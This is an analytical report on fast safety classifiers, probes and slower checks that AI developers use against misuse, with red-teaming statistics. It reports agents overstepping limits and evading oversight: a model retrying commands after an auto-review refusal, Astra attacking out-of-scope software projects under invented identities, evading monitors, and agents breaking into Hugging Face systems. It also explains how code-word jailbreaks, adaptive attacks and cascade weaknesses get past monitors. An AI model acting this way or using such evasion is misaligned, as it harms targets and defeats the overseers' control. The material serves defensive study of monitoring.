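A classifier can misjudge even a complete answer if it doesn't see the prompt. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for prompts and another that read only the answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past the answer classifier by telling the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. Without the prompt, the answer then looked like a harmless recipe.

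They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which rechecks the whole conversation as the answer grows. Unlike the classifiers Li and colleagues tested, it needed no special training for unfinished answers. Anthropic's existing prompt classifier worked well enough for this task.

The exchange classifier took about 50% more computation than the earlier pair because a Haiku-sized model reads both the prompts and the answers, while the pair used a smaller model for the answers. If prompts and answers are equally long and the smaller model needs a third as much computation per token, the pair uses 1 + ⅓ units and the exchange classifier uses 2, which is 50% more. The one-third is an assumption, as the paper doesn't give the smaller model's size. The increase would be much smaller for traffic with long prompts and short answers.

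In red-teaming, participants found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the earlier pair over 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000. The rate per query fell by about half, but with such small counts, the difference could be due to chance. At the earlier rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about 4 vulnerabilities on average, with about a one in five chance of 2 or fewer. The effort needed to break each system also suggests that the exchange classifier is more robust. Four attacks on the earlier pair worked on all eight target questions and took an average of 27 hours each to develop, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

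## How fast classifiers fail on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

Premise 4 of the argument from speed is that a monitor's errors make filtering unreliable at the scale of deployment. Standard tests can understate those errors because live traffic includes kinds of text absent from a classifier's training data (distribution shift), and some users search for inputs that it misclassifies. A monitor that is only slightly worse than another on a test with familiar inputs could therefore be far worse in use.

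### Nine tests of distribution shift

Kramár and colleagues designed their cyberattack tests to measure this. Their probes learned from 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and only 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The nine test sets differ from this mixture to varying degrees:

| Test set | Same kind in training data | Same kind used to set thresholds |
|---|---|---|
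| Harmless: ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless: short questions about security | Yes | No |
| Harmless: conversations about security | Yes | No |
| Harmless: ordinary very long prompts | No | No |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks over several turns | Yes | No |
| Attacks in very long prompts | No | No |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No |
| Automated red-teaming | No | No |

Even the sets marked "yes" twice can differ from the training data. The ordinary short prompts came from one Google product for training and another for testing. The team also set thresholds on prompts unrelated to coding, then tested on coding prompts alone. The largest change is in length. The short attacks have fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless prompts average more than 900,000.

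These are the shares of attacks that each classifier missed:

| Classifier | Short attacks | Very long prompts | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Automated red-teaming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 3.33% | 35.50% |
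| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 27.41% | 10.64% | 41.76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 10.64% | 33.87% |

The short attacks are the closest thing here to a standard test, and the mean linear probe missed fewer of them than Pro, the largest model. On very long prompts, the probe missed nearly all the attacks, while Pro missed about one in seven. A developer who had tested only short prompts would not have seen this failure.

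### Long prompts

On long prompts, the plain attention probe missed 88% of the attacks, while the selected probe missed 3%. The main difference is that the selected probe averages over short windows of text instead of over the whole prompt. Both were trained on the same short prompts. All the probes read the same layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so size can't explain why some failed on long prompts and others didn't.

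Training data mattered just as much. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data cut its miss rate from 87.88% to 1.34%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to build software that moved them in and out during training.

Both solutions raised the false alarm rate on harmless long prompts, from zero with the plain attention probe to about 1.2%. That would be high for a monitor that blocks requests outright, although few people send prompts of 900,000 tokens.

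The ranking of the best classifiers is uncertain because this test was small. The paper gives its size as 1,718 prompts in one place and 436 in another, after removing prompts that shared a request with the training data. But nearly all the published miss rates fit a total of 231 prompts. If that is the true number, the selected probe missed seven attacks and Flash missed fourteen. The 95% intervals would be roughly 1% to 6% for the probe and 3% to 10% for Flash, so the probe may not be better. The two simplest probes failed far too often for chance to be the explanation.

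A separate language model can also fail on long prompts, as Flash-Lite did with its 55% result. The larger Flash did much better, so size probably helped within the Gemini family. But results varied more among probes attached to a single model than among the three Gemini models, so a developer would learn more from a probe's pooling method and training data than from its size.

### Several turns and rewritten attacks

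The selected probe was much weaker on attacks that develop over a conversation, missing 26% of them, probably in part because its training data included only 41. Flash missed 14%. The gap was larger in the automated red-teaming set, where the probe missed 42.46% and Flash missed 20.65%.

Flash-Lite also missed about twice as many attacks as Flash in both sets. To catch these attacks, a classifier may have to work out what someone is asking for, and a better pooling method can't do that if the activations don't already contain that information. These results fit premise 3, that smaller classifiers make more errors, better than the long-prompt results do.

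Pooling still had a large effect. When the team took the highest token scores instead of averaging over windows, the same type of probe missed 23% of the automated attacks, close to Flash's rate. It wrongly flagged 12.8% of short harmless security questions, up from 6.7% with windows but still less than Flash's 14.1%. The researchers didn't select it because its results varied more between training runs.

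A low miss rate on unfamiliar attacks can also mean that a classifier flags almost anything unfamiliar. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5.4% of the multi-turn attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security.

The automated set that Kramár and colleagues call "adaptive" tests adaptation only weakly. Every classifier faced the same attacks, which nobody revised after seeing a particular classifier's results. Kramár and colleagues first built a system in which an attacking model learned from its failures over up to ten turns. On 100 requests, it did no better than repeating the first attempt, so they used a single attempt per request. A search over the attacking model's instructions raised its success rate from 20% to 26%. A separate model checked that the resulting answers were still harmful, since rewriting a request could have made it harmless.

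### Other tests on unfamiliar data

Other studies have found failures similar to those in Google's unusually detailed test. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious prompts on several models and datasets. The probes' accuracy was above 98% on familiar data and fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data.

An accuracy near zero, which is worse than guessing, probably means that the test set contained only one kind of prompt, such as harmful ones, and that the probe put nearly all of them on the wrong side of its threshold. Resetting the threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy, but only if the probe still scores harmful prompts higher than harmless ones.

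*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers on one dataset at a time after training them on the others. It uses about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which it merges because they are so similar. Of the resulting 17, six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could score well in an ordinary test by recognising each dataset's style. David and Fomin report that leaving the test dataset out of training lowered AUROC by 8 to 16 points. The dataset shortcuts found in the study did not account for this drop, they report, so its cause is still unclear.

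Ordinary typing errors can lower a probe's performance. *Latent Undertow* (2026) finds that a typo changes the activations strongly at the affected token and much less at later ones, so a probe that reads a single position is vulnerable if the typo is close to that position. Adding a suffix and reading the activations there removed 95% of the loss and left 0.6 percentage points, which implies an original loss of about 12 points. Training on text with typos left a loss of 3.7 points. As with long prompts, a design change that takes little compute solved most of the problem, which suggests that lack of capacity was not the main cause.

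Separate guard models have the same weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. Many of the public prompts were harmless, but judging from the published figures, the model also caught about 90% of the harmful ones, so the mix of prompts doesn't explain the drop.

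The drop may still exaggerate the problem. Young wrote the new prompts to be difficult, and some are arguably not harmful. One example in the paper is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a guard could reasonably let through. The drop could also have occurred because the guards had trained on the public prompts or learned their style, and the study can't separate these causes.

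Its conclusion that smaller guards may generalise better is less convincing. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 classified 51% of the new prompts correctly, compared with 25% for the 8-billion-parameter version. But 135 of the 145 new prompts should have been blocked, which favours a guard that flags a lot. On harmless prompts, the smaller version was right only 64% of the time, compared with 97% for the larger one.

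Two of the guards also answered harmful requests instead of classifying them, in 13.6% of responses from one guard and 11.1% from the other. An activation probe can't make this mistake because it produces only a score.

### Attackers who adapt

Distribution shift is unintentional, but an attacker can see which attempts fail and change the next one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who tailored their methods to each defence and spent considerable resources. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates were mostly near zero.

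Tests on old attacks overstate a classifier's robustness because attackers designed them to beat other systems. The developer may also have trained the classifier on similar examples. Even if the classifier catches every attack in an archive, an attacker needs to find only one new attack that gets past it.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tests probes against four kinds of adaptive attack. On a Llama model, the probe caught every attack of two kinds. For a third kind, variants selected for low probe scores, it caught only 65%, and about 30% of the variants succeeded. It stopped every attack of the fourth kind, but it also stopped every harmless example, so its perfect detection rate there is meaningless. On a Mistral model, a more specialised probe caught none of the adaptive attacks.

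Adaptive attacks also get past defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against several defences that had low attack success rates on a fixed test. These results are close to a worst case, because the adaptive test used 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability and counted only the most successful attack on each defence.

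A cascade gives an adaptive attacker a further advantage, because the stronger classifier checks only what the first stage flags. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that even a small loss of quality in the first stage could help an attacker considerably if that stage's mistakes are easier to find.

Suppose that a new attempt has a 2% chance of getting past the first stage and, separately, a 0.1% chance of getting past the second. (These numbers are invented.) The attacker needs to beat only one of them, so the chance of success per attempt is

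$$p = 1-(1-0.02)(1-0.001) \approx 2.1\%$$

The attacker would need about 48 attempts on average to get past the cascade, compared with 1,000 if the second stage checked every input. In 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 88% with the cascade and 10% with the second stage alone. The difference would look small on a fixed test, where the two systems would catch 97.9% and 99.9% of attacks.

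The attacker can then reuse whatever worked, so the cascade's average recall on past attacks is a poor predictor of its recall against that attacker.

A weak first stage matters even more if its score also counts toward the final verdict, as the probe's does in Anthropic's production system. An attacker who could reliably lower the probe's score would have a better chance of getting past both stages.

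However, a first stage that uses little compute isn't necessarily easy to beat. It only escalates inputs to the next stage, so the developer can set a low threshold and accept many false alarms. The attacker usually can't see its score, and a streaming probe keeps checking while the model writes the answer. Testing whether these advantages outweigh the classifier's weakness requires direct attacks on the whole system.

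### Red-teaming of Anthropic's four systems

Anthropic ran such tests on the four systems compared earlier. Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a serious failure when one attack got answers to at least six questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

With so few failures, chance has a large effect on the observed rates. If failures occur independently at a rate λ per query, the probability of finding *k* of them in *n* queries follows a Poisson distribution:

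$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\lambda n}(\lambda n)^k}{k!}$$

The 95% intervals below leave out rates at which a count this high, or this low, would have a probability of less than 2.5%.

| System | Guarded model | Queries | Serious failures | Failures per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
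| One classifier for the whole exchange | Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Cascade without a probe | Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Cascade with a probe | Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The final system had the lowest observed failure rate, but the data don't show that it is the most robust. If its true failure rate were the same as the first system's, there would be about a 15% chance that it would account for at most one of the 14 failures the two systems had in total. The evidence that it improves on the second or third system is even weaker. If the true rates of the last two systems matched the observed rates, researchers would need nearly 8 million queries on each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

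The counts give some support to the broader claim that the three later systems are more robust than the first. Together they had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries, or 8.1 per million. If nothing had improved, a result at least this favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is suggestive, but it depends on grouping the systems after seeing their results.

The counts also provide little evidence on whether a weak first stage helps attackers. The cascade without a probe had almost the same failure rate as the single exchange classifier, but the intervals are so wide that the cascade's true rate could be anywhere from about a sixth of the classifier's to ten times as high. The cascade also had a newer second stage, which could have hidden a weakness in the first.

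Even these intervals are probably too narrow. A red-teamer may send thousands of related queries while developing one attack, so the queries aren't independent, and one skilled participant could change the result. Cunningham and colleagues also counted queries only from people who had more than 5% of their requests refused. This removed users who weren't really red-teaming, but it makes the query count depend partly on how often each classifier refuses.

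Other conditions changed between tests. The guarded models differed, although the researchers expect this to matter little because earlier work found that robustness depends largely on the classifiers. For the two cascades, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions with their grading criteria. They also raised the maximum bounty to $35,000, increased the rewards for attacks that worked on all the questions, and reduced them for narrower attacks. Better information and larger prizes should make failures easier to find, which would make the later results more impressive, but the lower rewards for narrow attacks could have the opposite effect.

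Bounty programmes can also miss vulnerabilities that more determined attackers would find. No participant found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the version of the cascade without a probe. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Effort and the quality of answers

A monitor can be useful even if some attacks get past it. It could make successful attacks so hard to develop that most people give up, and leave those who persist with worse answers.

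Red-teaming gives some evidence of how much effort attacks take. The only attack that got answers to all eight questions from the second system took 100 hours to develop, compared with an average of 27 hours for the first. Red-teamers took an average of 33 hours to find a serious failure in the cascade without a probe, and 30 hours to find the single failure in the final system.

These times show no steady improvement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the quickest discovery took longer on the final system than on any other. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than the only discovery in a smaller test, even if the systems are equally hard to attack.

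The 30-hour figure also excludes everyone who tried and failed. With one serious failure in an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, the true average could be anywhere from about 300 to 69,000 hours per failure. Even 300 hours would deter someone who is merely curious, but an organised group could put in that much time. Whoever develops an attack can also share it, and the next user then needs hardly any time.

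There is better evidence that some attacks make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks, of the kinds that got past their first system, to Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half.

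An attacker would choose the second attack, and might find a third that does less damage to the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the difference between the two. They tested only these attacks, and a science exam may not show how much the attacks would degrade a model's practical instructions. A degraded answer can still be dangerous, since red-teamers could record a serious failure when an answer had only half the detail an unguarded model would give.

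No participant found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions, which suggests that the system limits how widely an attack works. But participants found only four such attacks in 695,000 queries to the first system, and at that rate they would have about a one in three chance of finding none in 198,000 queries to the final system.

Lower answer quality protects less when the guarded model is an agent. An attacker who hijacks an agent may need only one action, such as a bank transfer, and a model that reasons badly can still carry it out.

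## How developers combine fast filters with slower checks

Each of Anthropic's four systems let at least one serious attack through, and any fast monitor will probably do the same if people attack it for long enough. How much harm follows depends partly on slower checks, which take minutes, days or weeks. Premise 1 of the argument from speed, that a monitor must decide before the answer or action takes effect, is true only of harms that these later checks can't prevent.

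OpenAI describes its slower checks in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Most of the figures in them come from OpenAI's own tests, and a few come from its summaries of outside groups' results.

### A topic classifier and a reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage monitor for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT released in July 2025 that can browse the web and run programs. The monitor checks all of the agent's traffic for dangerous biology, including user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. A fast classifier first detects whether a text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model sorts the text into one of a written list of categories, which determines whether the user may see it. The list separates weapons work, high-risk research such as hands-on help with modifying a virus, and general scientific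 explanation.

| Stage | Question | Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Topic classifier | Is this about biology? | Text resembling real traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Is this dangerous biology? | Borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, with experts' labels | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI measured all four figures itself. The two recalls can't be multiplied to estimate the share of dangerous requests the monitor catches, which would give 80%, because their test sets are too different. The 96% covers biology of every kind, most of it harmless. A plain request for help with a pathogen is probably easier to recognise as biology than a passing mention of yeast, but a request in code words may be harder. The reasoning monitor's recall should be higher than 83.8% on undisguised requests, but it could be much lower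 against a new jailbreak.

The design makes premise 3, that smaller classifiers make more errors, matter less for the reliability of the whole system, because OpenAI gives the fast classifier an easier question than the slow one. The fast classifier only has to recognise biology, which takes much less judgement than telling vaccine research from weapons research. It therefore sends many texts to the second stage, including every biology student's homework. About a quarter of the texts it flags have nothing to do with biology, but most of those mistakes only add computation and perhaps a short delay.

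By April 2026 OpenAI was using the same design for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a cybersecurity topic classifier followed by a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open model for classifying text against a written policy. The card's section on safeguards does not report recall for either stage.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adding activation probes, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers, to the first stage for both biology and cybersecurity. If any first-stage classifier flags a text, the text goes to the reasoning model. In higher-risk uses, a probe also monitors Astra's activations while it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the server stops sending text to the user while a separate check confirms or clears the flag. This allows a slow check to run before the user sees the text, while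 delaying only flagged answers.

OpenAI tested Astra's two stages as a single system, using borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators had found, and synthetic examples of behaviour that hadn't appeared in traffic. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor performs comparably to GPT-5.5.

An outside group, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested Astra's complete biological safeguards, including the model's own refusals. OpenAI reports the results alongside those for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

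| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refused, of requests that SecureBio thought the system should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Refused, of benign requests | 1.0% | 4.7% |

The share of harmful requests that got through fell by half, but refusals of benign requests rose almost fivefold. A stricter threshold alone could produce this pattern. In the earlier bell-curve model, the scores of harmful and benign requests would be about 2.7 standard deviations apart for Sol and 2.6 for Astra, so the test results are not evidence that Astra's safeguards distinguish the two better. SecureBio also counted vague answers as refusals, and it had noted when testing Sol that the answers that got through varied widely in risk.

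### Evidence gathered over weeks

Most of OpenAI's slower checks judge accounts instead of single answers. A monitor that catches only half of someone's harmful requests would be a poor filter, because the other half get answers, but it would still be a good way to find the person. If its errors were independent, someone who made 20 harmful requests would have a 99.4% chance of being flagged at least five times. Someone trying to make a bioweapon would probably make far more than 20 over weeks or months.

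Counting flags also protects most harmless users. The person in the earlier example, with 20 exchanges a day and a false positive rate of 0.05%, gets an average of 0.3 false flags a month and has about a 1 in 63,000 chance of getting five or more. But a virologist with the same usage whose questions trigger false flags 1% of the time would get an average of six a month and have a 72% chance of reaching five. An automatic ban at five flags would catch virologists as well as bioweapon makers, so a person has to review the account before closing it.

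The monitor's errors aren't independent. An attacker with a jailbreak that the monitor can't detect may never trigger it again. Such attackers are easiest to notice while they are still looking for the jailbreak. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found an attack that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards, OpenAI replied that developing it would have raised many flags and eventually led to a ban. This is plausible, because in a separate exercise run by the security company Gray Swan, the system blocked red-teamers every four messages on average. However, someone who copies a finished jailbreak from the internet skips the search during which they would have been noticed.

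### What each slower check can prevent

The quickest of the slower checks is to review an answer after the user has received it. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's cybersecurity checks depended on whether it could store the conversation. If a customer's agreement ruled out storage, classifiers ran alongside the conversation and blocked high-risk messages, unless the customer had joined a programme for vetted security workers. When OpenAI could store conversations, it monitored usage and acted against malicious users later. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but investigators can't review a conversation later if nobody stored it. A later review can stop the next step of a long project, but it comes too late if the first answer contained everything the person needed.

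OpenAI says that its account-level enforcement may include monitoring an account more closely, blocking more of its requests, limiting its access to biology or cybersecurity features, or suspending it. Companies that serve many people through OpenAI's API can attach an identifier to each person's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the company. These measures can interrupt a campaign that takes weeks. They are less effective against someone who spreads the work over several accounts, a threat OpenAI plans for.

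Human investigators can consider context that a classifier may lack, such as whether a series of odd questions fits a real research project. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used biology experts for this and said it might report extreme cases to the police. It tested the process by sending two days of red-teaming traffic to its reviewers, who banned every active red-teamer. But OpenAI ran this test itself, and red-teamers, who ask for harmful content all day, are much easier to spot than a patient attacker who mixes a few harmful questions into ordinary work.

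Investigators also depend on the automated stage to select the right cases. OpenAI tested this with a monitor for the coding agents its own staff use. The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. It gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of its attempts on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled 3, and in 69% of its attempts on 63 borderline transcripts.

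OpenAI then removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, to simulate misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. Most of these cases would have received a flag without reaching a person. OpenAI said it was developing further stages to pick out unusual cases with low ratings.

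Fixing the fast filter is the slowest response. An OpenAI team collects jailbreaks from social media, a bounty programme and live traffic. It reproduces each attack, confirms that the monitor missed it, updates the automated systems and decides whether the model needs retraining. A fix protects against later uses of the attack but does nothing about people who have already used it.

Outside tests show that these repairs are often needed. In 2025, AISI found seven universal attacks on early versions of ChatGPT agent's safeguards, and OpenAI says it patched them all. In 2026, AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final set-up because the version it received had a configuration problem, so the only evidence for the repair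 comes from OpenAI.

### Responses to a flag

How much a false alarm inconveniences the user depends on what the system does next. The simplest response is to block the answer. A less disruptive one is to give a safer answer, for example one that explains how a vaccine works without giving a laboratory protocol. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to produce such answers themselves, an approach it calls "safe completions". The response to an ambiguous question then doesn't have to depend on a guess about the user's intent.

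OpenAI can also switch Astra to a stricter setting for accounts it considers higher-risk. In this setting, the model refuses most security work that has both defensive and offensive uses, which it would normally help with. This lets a slow check influence a fast one, because OpenAI can spend weeks assessing an account and then apply the result to the next answer without adding any delay.

Another response is to hand the request to a less capable model. OpenAI did this with its coding model GPT-5.3 Codex. If a user's behaviour looked suspicious, OpenAI moved that user to a model below its "High" level of cybersecurity capability. A wrongly flagged programmer could still get help, though probably of lower quality. However, the switch applied to the user, so it could also affect harmless requests. Switching models also protects potential victims only if the weaker model can't do the harmful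 task. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI stopped moving users to weaker models for cybersecurity and relied on blocking individual messages and acting against accounts.

OpenAI can also reduce false alarms by checking who a user is in advance. Its Daybreak programme gives vetted security workers a more permissive version of Astra called Daybreak Blue. In its own tests, OpenAI measured how many defensive tasks each version completed:

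| Task | Standard Astra | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---:|---:|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test a system (red-teaming) | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Defenders write such exploits to confirm that a flaw is real, so the standard safeguards block nearly all of this legitimate work. Identity checks can take days, but OpenAI needs to do them only once, and afterwards it has less need to guess someone's intentions from each message. The main weakness is that a thief who takes over a vetted account gets its permissions.

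### Checks before and after an agent acts

Account histories don't help when the harm takes one second. If an agent deletes a database that has no backup, later requests give the monitor no second chance to prevent the loss. A monitor that misses half of all harmful actions has a 50% chance of missing the deletion. To prevent the harm, the check also has to finish before the action starts.

OpenAI uses such a check, called Auto-review, in its coding tool Codex. Codex agents normally work in a sandbox, a closed-off workspace that limits what they can affect. When an agent wants to run certain commands outside the sandbox, a second model reviews them first and can block them. Only commands that could do harm outside the sandbox therefore have to wait for review. The sandbox works like the first stage of a cascade, but it sorts commands by what they can reach. An agent can't get past it just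 by making a harmful command look innocent, though it might by exploiting a flaw in the sandbox.

A block also works only if the agent accepts it. OpenAI tested this by starting agents right after Auto-review had refused a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by submitting a similar command, which gives the reviewing model another chance to make a mistake. Astra never tried to get around it, and it can't have learned the test itself because OpenAI built the test after training Astra. Still, this is a self-reported result from one artificial situation.

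The user can also be the slow check. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation before actions such as buying something or sending an email. In OpenAI's tests, it asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, which the company considers an underestimate, and in 100% of those involving financial transactions. Asking doesn't help if the agent goes ahead without an answer. In AISI's simulations of difficult cybersecurity tasks, Astra often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes continued after receiving only automated messages (27%).

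Astra's misalignment monitor looks for actions the user didn't authorise. It checks the agent's written reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, and can pause or end the task if it finds something serious. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can happen before the monitor steps in. It would probably act too late to stop an agent from deleting a database, for example.

A monitor that runs a minute behind has a better chance against harm that takes many steps. In the AISI simulations, Astra attacked open-source software projects by inventing identities, making useful contributions to gain the developers' trust, and then submitting malicious code. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. The monitor could still stop such an attack before anyone accepted the code,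 but AISI wasn't testing it, so these results don't show how often it would succeed.

How quickly the monitor can intervene also depends on how a customer connects to Astra. Some requests through the Responses API, one of OpenAI's interfaces for software developers, have no lasting identifier that links them into a conversation. The monitor can send an alert about such a request, but it can't automatically pause the conversation or assess how the request fits into a longer task. The customer's own security staff would have to stop the agent.

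Inside OpenAI, a similar monitor covers all of Astra's tool use and alerts staff who can stop the work. OpenAI introduced stricter controls on training and evaluation after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that retrospective tests suggested its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the attack. This implies that those safeguards weren't fully in force during the evaluation. The retrospective tests were also easier to pass because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like. The incident shows that a pre-deployment evaluation can itself need runtime monitoring when the model being tested has tools.

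A larger or slower monitor can still miss misbehaviour if neither the agent's reasoning nor its actions contain the evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to. Deleting a database would still be visible in the agent's actions, but deliberately poor work on a safety test would be much harder to recognise because it can look exactly like an honest mistake.

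### What testing before release can supply

Developers use pre-deployment evaluation to set the monitor's starting threshold. OpenAI chose its biology classifier's threshold using data resembling real traffic, so that the classifier would recognise at least 95% of biology-related content. Testers can also find weak spots faster than most attackers could, because developers can give them non-public information. AISI, for example, could read the policy that OpenAI's monitors applied and the monitors' reasoning.

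For Astra, OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used computation equivalent to 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. The search found new attacks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. To meet them, a jailbreak had to work across enough forbidden behaviour and leave the model capable enough to be useful.

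Evaluation can also forecast how many flags a monitor will raise. Anthropic made such a forecast from a month of shadow deployment. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff, had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn, and simulated their tools' responses. Its monitor rated 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's as seriously misaligned. At these rates, reviewers could expect about 630 cases from Astra and 1,350 from Sol per million similar tasks.

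The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that Astra misbehaves half as often. The monitor judged each turn largely by the model's written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. Astra also showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 9.6% of tasks, and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, though the remaining tasks may include some where a model noticed the test without writing it down. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects more generally to drawing conclusions about a model's alignment from flags on everyday tasks. The replay is more convincing as a forecast of the reviewers' workload, although outside customers may use Astra quite differently from OpenAI's staff.

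Evaluations can't include future traffic or attacks that nobody has invented yet. Their results can also become outdated without any new attack, because developers keep changing the model and its safeguards. For instance, OpenAI measured the monitor's recall on ChatGPT agent, but GPT-5 might phrase dangerous answers differently. Developers can use regression tests, which repeat old attacks after every change, to check whether an update has reopened a gap. These tests don't detect new gaps, so developers continue testing after release and add what their monitors and investigators find to the next test set.
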